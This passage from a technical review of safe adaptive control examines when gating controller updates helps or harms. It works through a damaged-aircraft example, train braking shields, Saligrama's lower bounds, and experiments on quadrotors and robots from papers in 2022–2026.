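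Choosing a very large bound on the norm may make the algorithm too cautious to explore, as *PACSBO* (2024) points out, so *PACSBO* estimates the norm from data instead. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. These methods still need some assumption connecting the settings they have tried to those they haven't. For example, a heater's smooth response at low gains may give little indication of a sharp change at higher ones.

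Fiedler and colleagues more simply base safety on the smoothness limit alone, as in the heater example. The Gaussian process then helps choose the next experiment but no longer determines which settings are safe. Their method was safe in numerical experiments and outperformed existing methods on several types of function. I think this is the better choice for most plants, since engineers can at least debate a limit expressed in degrees per unit of gain.

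Another option is to give up the guarantee of no violations. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes that SafeOpt's guarantee requires a correctly specified model class. The paper's own method uses online conformal prediction, so it has the limitation described earlier for margins that widen after a miss.

Feng and colleagues criticise safety guarantees based on Gaussian processes because the assumptions behind them are "nearly impossible to validate experimentally". Their own shields use explicit physical limits, which are easier to check but can still become false. In the train example, θ and φ are constants, and the shield only ever tightens its bounds.

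Suppose the shield has learned on dry rails that it can rely on 0.85 m/s² of braking, and then wet leaves reduce θ to 0.6. With φ still at 0.05, the train can brake at only 0.55 m/s². From 20 m/s it needs about 364 metres to stop, but the shield lets it wait to brake until 235 metres remain, so it overshoots by nearly 130 metres. Under the original bounds, the train would have started braking at 500 metres and stopped in time.

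A monitor could compare each measured deceleration with the certified rate and restore the original bounds if the train brakes too weakly. The monitor would help only if the train braked on the wet rails early enough to leave room for a longer stop.

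## When a gate blocks adaptation that was needed

Refusing an update can do harm, even though keeping a controller that has already worked seems cautious. This can happen when a fault has made the existing controller unsafe, when the plant changes faster than evidence about it accumulates, or when the only way to get the evidence is to take the action that needs permission.

### Faults that leave no safe default

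A gated design relies on either the existing controller or a fallback controller being safe while the gate stays shut, but after some faults neither is.

In the damaged aircraft, any roll grows by itself, and the ailerons can overcome it only while the roll rate is below 3 degrees per second. Suppose the damage may also have reversed the ailerons. The plant is then

x' = x + bu,

where b is 1 if the ailerons work normally and −1 if they are reversed. With the control law u = −kx, the first case needs a gain above 1 and the second a gain below −1, so no fixed gain suits both. The table shows what happens from a roll rate of 1 degree per second.

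| Command against the roll | Normal ailerons | Reversed ailerons |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches 3 after 1.10 s | Reaches 3 after 1.10 s |
| Full strength (3) | Roll stops | Reaches 3 after 0.41 s |
| Small test (0.5) | Reaches 3 after 1.61 s | Reaches 3 after 0.85 s |

The two plants behave identically with no command, so a gate that blocked every command until it had evidence about b would use up the 1.10 seconds and learn nothing. If the controller runs the small test instead, the roll rate after 0.2 seconds is about 1.11 with normal ailerons and 1.33 with reversed ones. A decent gyroscope can detect that difference, and the aircraft is still recoverable in both cases.

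At a roll rate of 2.9, the aircraft has only a few hundredths of a second left, which is too short for any test. The designer must therefore decide in advance which way to guess, because not guessing also loses the aircraft.

### Commitment and precommitment information

The small test uses little of the aircraft's remaining margin. Saligrama studies plants in which informative actions use up the same margin that keeps the plant safe. His analysis depends on two definitions.

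A controller commits when it first takes an action that leaves no safe continuation under a model that is still plausible. For example, the earlier robot driving towards a wall at 2 m/s needs 2 metres to stop if the floor is wet. It commits when it gets closer than 2 metres without braking, because it can then stop in time only if the floor is dry.

Precommitment information is the most evidence distinguishing the true model from the alternative that any safe controller can gather before committing. The result of the committing action doesn't count, however informative, because it arrives after the decision, as when a robot learns that the floor is wet by skidding on it.

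Saligrama measures this evidence in nats, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the records that the two models would produce up to the moment of commitment. Roughly, 2 nats favour the true model by 7 to 1, and 13.8 nats by a million to 1.

### The lower bound on lost performance

Suppose the device in Saligrama's thermal-headroom example is healthy, but the controller cannot yet exclude the possibility that it is worn. Let α be the highest chance of commitment that the safety rule allows on a worn device. Let p be the chance that the controller never commits on a healthy one, and D the precommitment information. Unless p is already at least 1 − α, it must satisfy

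p ln(p/(1 − α)) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/α) ≤ D.

The left side measures how differently the controller behaves on the two devices. The proof relies on the controller deciding whether to commit using only its record so far. Processing the record cannot separate two models better than the record itself does, so a controller that almost always commits on healthy devices and almost never on worn ones needs records that differ at least as much as its behaviour does. If D is small and α is tiny, p has to be large.

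Let G be the extra reward that a controller can earn on a healthy device only by committing. On average, the learner earns at least pG less than a controller that knows the device is healthy, apart from a small correction for runs that break the safety limit.

In this example, the wear parameter and headroom are both 1, and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. As before, the reward for each command equals its size, and the worn device's headroom limits the sum of the squared commands to 1. The available evidence is therefore at most 1/(2 × 0.5²), or 2 nats. Over 1,000 rounds, the permitted risk of 1/T² is one in a million, and a controller that reliably commits on healthy devices needs ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, of evidence.

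Solving the inequality with D = 2 and α = one in a million gives p of at least 0.82, so a healthy device has at most an 18% chance of ever operating beyond the limits meant for a worn one. If the largest command is 1, a controller told that the device was healthy would score 1,000 over the run. A controller that stays within the worn device's limits can score at most √1,000, or about 32, by spreading its headroom evenly. The expected loss is at least 0.82 × 968, or about 795.

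Saligrama also gives a simpler bound, p ≥ ½e^(−D) − α, which guarantees a loss of only about 66 here. He uses this bound for several of his main results, so their constants can greatly understate the loss.

Over a million rounds, with a permitted risk of one in a trillion, the healthy device's best chance of escape drops to about 8%.

### Regulation with a hidden reserve

The thermal device is artificially simple, and one might suspect that the result depends on its unusual reward. Saligrama therefore proves a similar result for an ordinary control task, keeping a quantity x near zero:

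x(t+1) = ρx(t) + w − p(t).

Here w is a constant push, ρ is the share of x that carries over to the next step, and p(t) is now the correction from one of two actuators. One actuator drains a hidden reserve that must not run out, but the controller has no direct information about which one. A noisy sensor measures how fast the reserve is draining.

With ρ = 0.5 and w = 1, x settles at 2 if the controller does nothing. If the penalty for each step is x² plus the squares of the two commands, doing nothing gives a penalty of 4 per step. A steady correction of 1 holds x at zero and reduces the penalty to 1. But if the correcting actuator might be the one draining a reserve of 1 unit, the controller can safely apply only one step's worth of correction in total. After that, the penalty is about 3 per step higher than with steady correction for the rest of the run, even if the other actuator was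 draining the reserve.

The evidence is again limited because testing the actuator means using it. With sensor noise of 1 and commands of at most 1, the test can provide at most about 1 nat of evidence. Measuring x perfectly doesn't help, since x behaves the same way whichever actuator drains the reserve.

Saligrama also considers a version in which commands can be positive or negative. In this version, the drain on the reserve depends on the square of the command, so reversing commands uses up more of the reserve instead of restoring it. The loss still grows in proportion to the length of the run.

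Even a slight drain can cause the problem. Suppose the correcting actuator might drain the reserve at only 1% of the original rate. The controller can apply 100 steps' worth of correction, but a run of 10,000 steps needs 10,000 steps' worth. The slight drain is also much harder to detect, because the available evidence falls to at most 0.005 nats. By Saligrama's bound, the controller loses more than nine-tenths of the possible benefit. Engineers can't solve this by arguing that the suspected effect is small, unless it is still small when added up over the whole run.

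### Braking, where the gate can open

In Saligrama's braking example, the safe action is also informative. A vehicle with brakes of unknown strength repeatedly approaches a wall from a fixed distance, brakes as hard as possible, and returns to the start. Its reward is higher when it approaches faster.

Suppose the distance is 1 metre and the braking rate is somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s². The vehicle starts at 1 m/s, which is safe even with the weakest brakes. The controller measures the braking rate at each stop, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s². It averages the measurements, subtracts a margin for error and chooses a speed that would be safe at the resulting rate.

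The table covers the case where the true rate is 1 m/s² and the average happens to equal it. The margin allows a total risk of 1 in 25 million over the run.

| Completed stops | Margin (m/s²) | Braking rate relied on (m/s²) | Approach speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.37 |
| Rate known | 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

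The gate allows almost no adaptation during the first 15 stops, then allows most of the possible improvement within 100 stops. It can do this because a stop, unlike a test of the thermal device, doesn't make the next one less safe.

The margin is necessary even with plentiful data. A controller that used the plain average would overestimate the brakes half the time and hit the wall whenever it did. More measurements make each overshoot smaller but no less likely. By Saligrama's formula, such a controller has an 82% chance of at least one collision by its 11th approach and a 94% chance by its 101st.

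### The scope of the result

The lower bound applies when a controller must be safe with high probability under every plausible model. The permitted risk makes a large difference. In the next table, only that risk changes, and the thermal device's 2 nats stay fixed.

| Permitted risk on a worn device | Evidence needed for reliable commitment | Highest possible chance that a healthy device escapes |
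|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 nats | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats | 58% |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 nats | 18% |

A gate designer who can accept a 10% risk may therefore have no serious problem. The theorem may not apply to a rule that limits the total number of violations rather than their probability under each model.

The condition also applies equally to every model, however rare. If only one device in 10 million is worn, running every device at full power would cause a violation less than once per million devices. The policy would still fail the condition because it would almost certainly cause a violation on a worn device. A regulator might want that protection for a patient with an unusual medical condition, but it could be excessive for a cheap, replaceable motor.

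Saligrama's theorem does not require linear dynamics or Gaussian noise, but it assumes that at least one policy is safe under every plausible model. This assumption fails for the aircraft with possibly reversed ailerons once it is rolling too fast to test them. Even with plenty of evidence, the controller also needs a safe way to move from its cautious behaviour to the better one, and Saligrama proves that such a route exists only in certain cases, such as braking.

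### Evidence that expires

Even a plant that allows unlimited safe testing can change before testing ends. Suppose a gate compares a candidate with the current controller on a plant that is wearing out, and the candidate's true advantage can shift by as much as 0.01 percentage points per trial. A result from 1,000 trials ago could now be wrong by 10 percentage points.

A gate that averages the last n trials must allow for both chance and drift. The Hoeffding margin for chance is about √(6/n) at 95% confidence, which shrinks as n grows. The average trial is n/2 trials old, so with drift of 0.0001 per trial, the allowance for drift is 0.0001 × n/2, which grows with n.

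| Trials averaged | Margin for chance | Allowance for drift | Smallest measured gain that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17.3 points | 1.0 points | 18.3 points |
| 840 | 8.5 points | 4.2 points | 12.7 points |
| 2,400 | 5.0 points | 12.0 points | 17.0 points |
| 5,000 | 3.5 points | 25.0 points | 28.5 points |

The gate works best with a test of about 840 trials, but even then it cannot pass a gain below 12.7 points. On a constant plant, 2,400 trials would be enough to confirm a gain of 5 points. On this drifting plant, a 5-point gain could never pass, however long the gate waited, unless the drift were slower than about one point per 1,600 trials or the gate used a test with a smaller margin for chance.

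SafeOpt approves untried settings that are close to ones already tested. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) modifies the method so that these approvals can expire. At each time step, the algorithm lowers each setting's guaranteed safety score by the most that the score could have changed, unless newer data justify a higher one.

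In the earlier heater example, a run at a gain of 2.6 left at least 4 degrees of headroom, which was enough to approve gains up to 3.0. Suppose sediment can remove up to half a degree of headroom per day. A week later, the run guarantees only half a degree, which is enough to approve gains up to 2.65. After eight days it guarantees no headroom, so an operator who wants to return to 3.0 must repeat the tests.

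In a simulated station with three gas compressors, Li and colleagues' approved set contained 73.9% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's. But it also covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region, and the total loss relative to the best safe settings was 74.9% higher. Expiry does not always increase total loss, though. In a simpler synthetic problem, the total loss was 77.3% lower than SafeOpt's, whose approved set contained settings that had become unsafe.

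The approved set can also become empty, which stops the algorithm. Stopping may be the right response to missing evidence, but something still has to control the compressors. The algorithm also needs an upper bound on how fast the plant can change. Li and colleagues acknowledge that engineers may struggle to provide one and offer a practical version that uses the statistical model's uncertainty band instead.

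*Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) describes an algorithm that tunes a small quadcopter's position controller and discards old evidence only after signs of a change. When measured performance differs from the prediction by more than noise and uncertainty can explain, the algorithm returns to a backup controller, clears the approved set and starts exploring again.

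The new algorithm was tested in simulation by multiplying all the gains of a quadcopter's attitude controller by 0.65 partway through. A version of SafeOpt that kept exploring with the set of settings it had approved before the change crashed in all 50 runs. The new algorithm never crashed, and neither did a version of SafeOpt that had stopped exploring before the change, so these crashes came from trying new settings based on old evidence. On real quadcopters, with the gains multiplied by 0.40, each version of SafeOpt crashed in 2 of 10 runs and the new algorithm in none. Ten runs are too few to show how large the advantage is.

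This approach avoids needless refusals because it keeps useful evidence while the plant stays the same. When Holzapfel and colleagues gave the simulated quadcopter a new flight path that barely affected performance, the algorithm didn't reset. However, their safety proof holds only if the algorithm detects every important change, the settings in use remain safe when the change happens, and the backup controller is safe in every condition. If a fault leaves no safe backup, resetting the gate only switches from one unsafe controller to another.

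### Better sensors and repeatable tests

When a lack of evidence limits adaptation, a designer can change the plant so that it provides more. In the thermal example, halving the sensor noise quadruples the available evidence to 8 nats. This is still less than the 13.8 nats needed for 1,000 rounds, and longer runs need more.

Saligrama compares the original sensor, which responds only while the device is running a command, with one that reads the remaining headroom. The second works better because it still provides evidence while the controller rests. If the controller runs a short test that would use half of a worn device's headroom and then rests, the headroom is 1 for a healthy device and 0.5 for a worn one, and this difference persists. With the same noise of 0.5, each reading adds half a nat, so 28 readings are enough. The controller loses a few dozen rounds of useful work instead of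 most of the run.

Another option is to make the test repeatable. If cooling restores 0.1 units of headroom per round, the controller can keep sending small commands without using up its margin, and it gathers 13.8 nats in about 59 rounds on average. A rate of 0.01 is also enough, but takes about 590 rounds, more than half of the run. Designers of physical plants therefore have a reason to consider extra cooling or a larger battery, which may improve learning more than a better algorithm would.

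A gate can also allow partial adaptation. Saligrama simulates a system with a fault in one of eight places and 36 rounds to look for it. A controller that guards against all eight possibilities earns 0.157 per round, compared with 1 for a controller that knows the location. A third controller rules out a location only when the evidence against it is strong, then guards against the rest. It earns 0.389 per round. It identifies a single location in only 10.6% of the runs, so most of the gain comes from partial knowledge. In 100,000 runs, it never rules out the true location.

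### Recovery with frozen parameters

If a gate cannot approve new parameters in time, a designer can leave the controller unchanged and correct its commands. *RoboAda* and a similar system, ReGround, do this for robots whose policies turn camera images into movements.

*RoboAda* (2026) addresses changes that a camera can't show before the robot moves, such as motors that carry out only half of each command. That fault becomes detectable once the robot moves, and the method recovered most of the lost motion within four chunks of actions. A heavier payload is harder to detect in advance because the only evidence comes from picking it up.

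ReGround, the method in *Right Goal, Wrong Body* (2026), uses a model of the altered robot to choose commands that follow the frozen policy's intended path. A monitor keeps the correction off until it detects a change in the robot's behaviour. The monitor is also a gate, but it doesn't test whether the correction is safe.

*Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) studies how much freedom such a correction should have. The method freezes a robot's trained policy and adds a second program that learns during operation. The robot receives the sum of their commands. Designers can keep the tested policy, but they still have to justify the learned addition.

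The correction has a maximum size. A direction rule also weakens any part of the correction that opposes the frozen policy's command, and the remaining rules strengthen the correction when performance is poor or particular joints keep missing their targets. In one experiment, the friction under a simulated four-legged robot more than doubled during a run. The table shows how many steps the robot took to regain half of its lost performance as the researchers added these rules one by one.

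| Correction | Average steps to regain half the loss |
|---|---|
| None | Not within 4,500 |
| Learned, with no limits | Not within 4,500 |
| Size limit added | 3,834 |
| Direction rule added | 448 |
| Overall strength tied to performance | 409 |
| Strength adjusted for each joint | 189 |

Making the unrestricted learner four times as large did not fix its problems, so the limits mattered more than the learner's size. When the motors weakened to 76% of their normal strength, the method was slower than a classical model-reference adaptive controller, taking 3,962 steps compared with 2,442. But the classical controller earned much less reward over the whole run.

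The evidence from physical robots is thinner. On a robot arm with weakened motor commands, average recovery time fell from 498 steps to 401 over 10 trials. This difference is about one standard error, if the trials were independent, because the results varied so much between trials. A test on a wheeled robot had a single trial, which Jayasinghe and colleagues present only as a feasibility check.

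The method also assumes that the frozen policy still broadly stabilises the robot. In simulation, the correction sped up recovery from moderate faults, but under the most severe motor fault the robot failed with or without it. The combined controller has no stability proof.

A limited correction may not be enough for the damaged aircraft. Suppose the frozen controller has a gain of 0 and the correction can change the roll rate by at most 0.5 degrees per second every second. The correction can stop a roll only while the roll rate is below 0.5 degrees per second, so it cannot recover from a gust that leaves the aircraft rolling at 1 degree per second. A larger limit would help, but it would also allow a mistaken correction to do more damage. If the frozen controller were active and the ailerons were reversed, its commands would push the wrong way, and the direction rule would weaken the correction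 the aircraft needed.

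## Choosing which changes to gate

A designer can gate some changes and permit others. The choice depends on how likely a change is to do harm, how reliably the monitor would detect that harm, and what the plant loses while the controller waits for evidence.

### Weighing the two errors

Suppose a change is harmful with probability p. The monitor and fallback controller catch a harmful change in time with probability c, and an uncaught one costs H. A good change brings a benefit B. An expected-cost rule permits the change when

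p(1 − c)H < (1 − p)B.

The left side is the expected loss from a wrong permission, and the right side is the expected loss from a wrong refusal. For example, p = 0.02, H = 1,000 and B = 1 roughly represent a choice between a small gain in comfort and the risk of a serious accident. If the monitor catches 90% of harmful changes, the left side is 2 and the right side is 0.98, so the rule is to refuse the change. If the monitor catches 99%, the left side falls to 0.2, so the rule is to permit it. The decision changes at a catch rate of about 95.1%.

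Now suppose a fault has left no safe default, and the old controller would lose the aircraft half the time. For a good change that prevents this, B is half of 1,000, or 500. The right side becomes 490, while the left side is only 20 even without a monitor. The rule would permit the change without a monitor as long as p was below one-third.

A gate gives the designer a third option besides permitting or refusing every change. Suppose the gate stops 90% of harmful changes but refuses half of the good ones. The table gives the expected gain per proposed change, compared with keeping the old controller.

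| Situation | Permit everything | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|
| B = 1, monitor catches 90% | −1.02 | +0.29 |
| B = 1, monitor catches 99% | +0.78 | +0.47 |
| B = 500, monitor catches 90% | +488 | +245 |

The gate is worth having only in the first row. A better monitor makes it unnecessary, and an urgent fault makes its wrong refusals too harmful. The same aircraft could therefore reasonably gate changes that save fuel but allow changes that follow a fault without gating them.

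### Why expected cost may be the wrong rule

Engineers rarely have the numbers the rule requires. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches more than 95.1% of harmful changes, it must catch 60 out of 60. If 2% of changes are harmful, engineers would need about 3,000 changes to get 60 harmful ones. They can create harmful changes on purpose to test the monitor, but only of kinds they have thought of.

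The rule also lets many small benefits outweigh a disaster. At a catch rate of 99%, one change in 5,000 does uncaught harm. Over 5,000 changes, the expected benefit is 4,900 and the expected harm is 1,000, so the rule allows the changes even though the chance of at least one accident is 63%. That risk may be acceptable if the accident would spoil a batch of product, but it is much harder to defend if the accident would kill someone and the benefits go to other people. The calculation also counts later benefits that would be lost if an aircraft were destroyed early.

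If H is 1 million, the monitor must catch 99.995% of harmful changes, and showing that it does would require testing it on about 61,000 harmful changes without a miss. So if a defender of the rule argues that H was too low, the answer depends almost entirely on numbers that nobody can measure.

The main alternative is to cap the probability of a violation. In Saligrama's analysis, the chance of breaking any limit during the run must be at most η under every initially plausible model. The cap has to cover every model because engineers must approve the controller before they know which model is true. They have to choose η and decide which models to include, but they don't need to assign a numerical penalty to a disaster or a probability to each model.

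A cap has the opposite weakness, because it ignores benefits. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of uncaught harm over the whole run. The cap then allows about five changes if the catch rate is 99%, but at 90% it allows none, even when the old controller is likely to lose the aircraft. If every option exceeds the cap, including doing nothing, the cap provides no way to choose among them. A reasonable approach is to apply the cap first, then use expected cost to choose among the options that pass. If none passes, the designer can take the option with the lowest chance of a violation.

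### Estimating freely and gating the application

The mildest mixed design lets the parameter estimate change at every time step but requires permission before the controller uses the new value. A noisy reading or a faulty probe can then corrupt the estimate without immediately affecting the plant.

This kind of gate can be fast. In the damaged aircraft, an estimator running in the background might identify the new value of a in 0.2 seconds. During that time, the roll rate grows from 1 to about 1.22 degrees per second under the old gain of 0, and the controller can then switch straight to the correct gain of 3. With continuous adaptation at a learning rate of 1, the roll rate reached 1.4. The gate does better here because it makes one well-supported change instead of many small ones.

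The design reduces wrong permissions caused by temporary errors in the estimate. It does not prevent wrong refusals when the old controller produces uninformative data, as in the steadily running water heater. The eventual switch can also disturb the plant, so it may need its own certificate.

### Tightening freely and loosening on evidence

Many controllers work within limits, such as the braking rate that a train's safety shield relies on. An asymmetric gate lets the system tighten a limit on slight evidence but requires strong evidence to loosen it. This suits plants in which an unnecessary restriction does little harm but a missing one can cause an accident.

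The train example shows how the two standards interact. The train brakes at 0.9 m/s² on dry rails, but wet leaves would cut that to 0.55. The shield relies on a rate of 0.85, and each measurement of the braking rate has a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose one weak reading returns the shield to its original cautious bounds, and loosening them again takes 100 consecutive readings with no weak ones.

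| Reading that triggers tightening | False alarms on dry rails | Share of dry-rail readings taken at the looser limit | Average readings needed to notice wet leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 m/s² | 1 in 44 | 10% | 2.5 |
| Below 0.3 m/s² | 1 in 740 | 87% | 9.5 |

With the sensitive trigger, false alarms keep resetting the count, so the train rarely benefits from what it has learned. The less sensitive trigger keeps most of the benefit but takes almost four times as many readings to detect the leaves. Asymmetric gating reduces wrong permissions after conditions get worse, but it increases wrong refusals.

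*An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2025) describes set-membership identification, which can supply the evidence for loosening. The controller starts with a range for each unknown parameter that is sure to contain its true value. Measurements rule out values, so the range can only shrink, and the controller needs less caution as the range narrows.

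For example, suppose disturbances change the damaged aircraft's roll rate by at most 0.1 degrees per second every second. With no command and a roll rate of 1 degree per second, a measured acceleration of 1.05 degrees per second squared means that a lies between 0.95 and 1.15. At a roll rate of 0.05, the same limit on disturbances leaves a range of possible values for a that is 4 wide, which rules out very little.

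Fisher and colleagues warn that the method does not extend easily to parameters that vary over time. If further damage raised a to 1.5, the range from 0.95 to 1.15 would no longer contain it and could never widen. A monitor could detect a large change because no value of a would fit both the old data and the new. It could then restore the original range, which would add the half of the asymmetric gate that the method lacks, a way to widen the range.

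The approach also requires designers to know which direction of change is safer. For the water heater, a lower gain is safer. In the damaged aircraft, too low a gain lets the roll grow, while too high a gain makes a delayed aileron oscillate, so neither direction is safe by default.

### Adapting freely behind a filter on actions

Another design leaves the adaptation law alone and checks each command. The usual check uses a control barrier function, h, which measures the room left before a limit. If the roll rate x must stay below 1.2 degrees per second, then h = 1.2 − x. The filter passes the command closest to the one requested that satisfies

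h' ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number. The room may shrink, but more and more slowly as the limit approaches.

This calculation needs a model of the plant. With α = 2 and a roll rate of 1, the roll rate may rise by at most 0.4 degrees per second every second. After the fault, a filter that still used the healthy value a = −2 would allow commands u up to 2.4. The true maximum, with a = 1, is −0.6, so the ailerons must actively oppose the roll. A robust filter avoids this mistake by always assuming the worst plausible value, but it interferes unnecessarily with a healthy aircraft.

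*Safe and Stable Adaptive Control for a Class of Dynamic Systems* (Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2023) applies the filter to the reference model instead, since its equations are known exactly. Adaptation then draws the aircraft towards a model that stays within the limit. The aircraft itself is safe only if adaptation settles before the aircraft gets close to the limit.

Fisher and colleagues remove that condition with an error-based safety buffer, which keeps the reference model further from the limit than the aircraft is from the reference model. Let x_m be the model's roll rate, h_m = 1.2 − x_m its remaining room, and e = x − x_m the tracking error. The filter now requires

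h_m' ≥ −αh_m + Δ,

where Δ is the buffer. (The full method adds a small constant.) In the one-gain aircraft, with α and the model's damping a_m both equal to 2, their formula reduces to

Δ = Ψ|xe|/h_m,

where Ψ is the largest error that the estimate of a could have. The buffer grows with the tracking error and as the model approaches the limit.

The formula works because it keeps h_m² − e² from becoming negative. Write â for the estimate of a, so that the error obeys e' = −2e + (a − â)x. Half the rate of change of h_m² − e² is then

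h_m·h_m' − e·e' ≥ −2h_m² + Ψ|xe| + 2e² − (a − â)xe ≥ −2(h_m² − e²).

The last step holds because Ψ is at least as large as the true error in the estimate. If h_m starts at least as large as |e|, it stays that way, so the aircraft's own room, h_m − e, never becomes negative.

Suppose a gust leaves the damaged aircraft rolling at 1 degree per second, the reference model is at rest, and the designer knows only that a lies between −2 and 1.5. The buffer starts at about 2.9, so the filter commands the model to roll the other way. Solving the equations numerically with a learning rate of 1 gives a peak roll rate of about 1.07 degrees per second, compared with 1.4 without the buffer. For about 0.8 seconds, the aircraft follows a command the pilot did not give. The buffer then shrinks with the tracking error and disappears, even if the estimate of a is wrong.

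The proof assumes constant parameters within a known range, exact measurements, and commands of any size carried out without delay. Fisher and colleagues also give a version for control surfaces of unknown strength. It uses worst-case assumptions near the limit and relies on the adapted controller further away, shifting gradually between the two so that the command does not jitter. The sign of the strength must still be known, so the guarantee does not cover reversed ailerons.

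### How fast the adaptation behind a filter must be

Adaptive control barrier functions take a different route, in which the error in the estimate uses up some of the room at the start. Lopez and Slotine (2022), in *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions*, give the resulting condition on the learning rate:

γ ≥ (largest parameter error)²/(2 × starting room).

If the parameter error can be as large as 3.5, an aircraft that starts at rest with a safety margin of 1.2 needs a learning rate of at least 5.1. If it starts at a roll rate of 1, the margin is only 0.2 and the learning rate must be at least 31. Lopez and Slotine's law also speeds up adaptation during operation whenever the parameter changes themselves threaten safety.

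The condition requires the fastest learning close to the limit, where the oscillations that fast learning may cause are most dangerous to the aircraft. *High Order Tuners for Adaptive Safety of Robotic Systems* (Mirtaba and Cohen, 2026) therefore lets a first estimate learn quickly and gives the controller a smoothed copy of it. This separates estimation from application, but it is not an evidence test, because a lasting error will still reach the controller.

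Smoothing makes the controller's information older, so Mirtaba and Cohen add a safety margin that grows with the amount of smoothing. The margin can be large. For the aircraft with 0.2 of room and a learning rate of 31, smoothing over a tenth of a second would require the room to grow by about 6 degrees per second every second, which takes a stronger command than these ailerons can carry out.

A filter on actions reduces the harm from wrongly permitted parameter changes without refusing any change, which makes it attractive after a fault. But it leaves bad parameters in place, and they can make the aircraft handle badly inside the limit. It also enforces only the limits that the designer wrote into h.

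### The Neural Barriers flights

*Neural Barriers* applies several of these ideas to a 38-gram quadrotor. Its filter uses a neural network to learn the forces missing from the basic model, and widens its safety margin when recent predictions have been poor. In the simulations, the filter computes a command 100 times a second, adjusts the margin 10 times a second, and receives a newly trained network about twice a second.

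The system installs each new network without testing it first. It then discards the old calibration data and measures the new network's errors on data not used in its training. This design is permissive, but how cautiously the system acts depends on how well the latest change is working.

In the physical experiments, the quadrotor flew a figure-eight past two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind from three fans. It had to stay at least 1 metre from the centre of each obstacle. The table gives averages over five trials for each filter.

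| Filter | Time inside the forbidden zone | Average distance from its edge |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, no wind | 0% | 0.13 m |
| Robust | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Older adaptive filters, two versions | 53% | 0.06 m |
| Online learning, first network trained after 4 s of data | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Online learning, first network trained after 20 s of data | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Trained in advance, first stage | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
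| Trained in advance, second stage | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

The robust filter has to be more cautious because it never relies on what the system has learned. Wind doubled the system's average distance from the forbidden zone under this filter. Online learning with 20 seconds of initial data removed about four-fifths of that increase, but the system spent about six times as long inside the zone as it did with the robust filter.

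The older adaptive filters assume that the missing force is a known pattern multiplied by unknown constants. The fans' wind did not fit the patterns the researchers supplied, and aircraft using these filters spent more than half of each flight in the forbidden zone. A filter behind free adaptation therefore works well only if the form of its model can fit the actual force.

Waiting for more data before training the first network cut the time in the zone from 1.43% to 0.38%, and the average depth of the worst incursion from about 12 centimetres to less than one. A minimum data requirement is about the simplest gate possible, and here it added only about 16 seconds. With five trials per version, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

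More learning did not always help. The second stage of advance training brought the quadrotor closer to the obstacles but more than tripled its time in the zone.

These figures do not support the paper's claim of safety "at all time" or its statement that the version trained in advance stayed safe throughout. They fit the 90% confidence level the researchers chose for the flights, since a margin that may fail one time in ten will sometimes fail near an obstacle.

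The flights also used an approximate margin, because the method cannot measure the missing forces directly. The paper gives a wider, proven margin that avoids the approximation but assumes bounds on how sharply the forces and trajectories can change. In a simulation with changing forces and one obstacle, online learning kept an average distance of 0.36 metres with the approximate margin and 2.62 metres with the proven one. The robust filter, which does not learn, kept 1.59 metres, so the learning system was the more cautious of the two when it used the proven margin. None of the three broke the limit in 10 trials.

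### Adapting within a recovery envelope

A system's record of recoveries can also determine how freely it may adapt. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) defines a learner's recovery envelope as the range of changes from which it has safely recovered.

The method summarises recent experience as a point in a learned space, where nearby points represent similar conditions. It predicts where that point will be a short time later and measures the distance between the two, A. From training runs, it collects the distances after which violations fell below a target rate within a set time, and sets its capacity, C, to a chosen percentile of them. While A is at most C, the learner acts under its normal limits. When A is greater than C, the permitted risk of each action falls in proportion to the excess, and a shield replaces actions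 that are above the permitted risk. For example, if C is 2 and A is 3, the ratio A/C is 1.5, which exceeds 1 by 0.5. With a normal risk threshold of 0.3 and a tightening strength of 0.2, the threshold falls by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, to 0.2.

Outside the envelope, the method restricts the learner's actions but lets it keep updating its parameters. It therefore wrongly permits fewer actions during unfamiliar changes, but it still wrongly refuses actions when the system could have coped with a larger change than any in its record.

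Tomashevskiy tested the method on simulated cars merging into traffic, with 10 runs per version. In the 1,000 steps after each change in traffic, violations occurred in 6.9% of steps with an unprotected learner and 4.4% with the full method. Between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a change, the rates were 7.0% with the unprotected learner, 4.0% with the full method, and 3.1% with a simpler version that used only the shield.

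The experiment provides little evidence about the envelope itself. Traffic conditions changed on about half of all steps, so each 1,000-step window contained roughly 500 further changes and could not show recovery from a single one. The experiment also included no comparison with an ordinary shield that ignored the envelope. Tomashevskiy does not fully report driving performance, which would be needed to judge the harm from wrong refusals.

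Another weakness of the method is that it sets C using only the changes that ended in recovery. Suppose the record holds 100 shifts of size 1, all followed by recovery, and 100 shifts of size 3, 40 of them followed by recovery. The 80th percentile of size among the 140 shifts that ended in recovery is 3, so the method would treat a shift of size 3 as within capacity even though most shifts of that size did not end in recovery. Calculating the recovery rate separately for each size would fix this.

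### Spending a budget of violations

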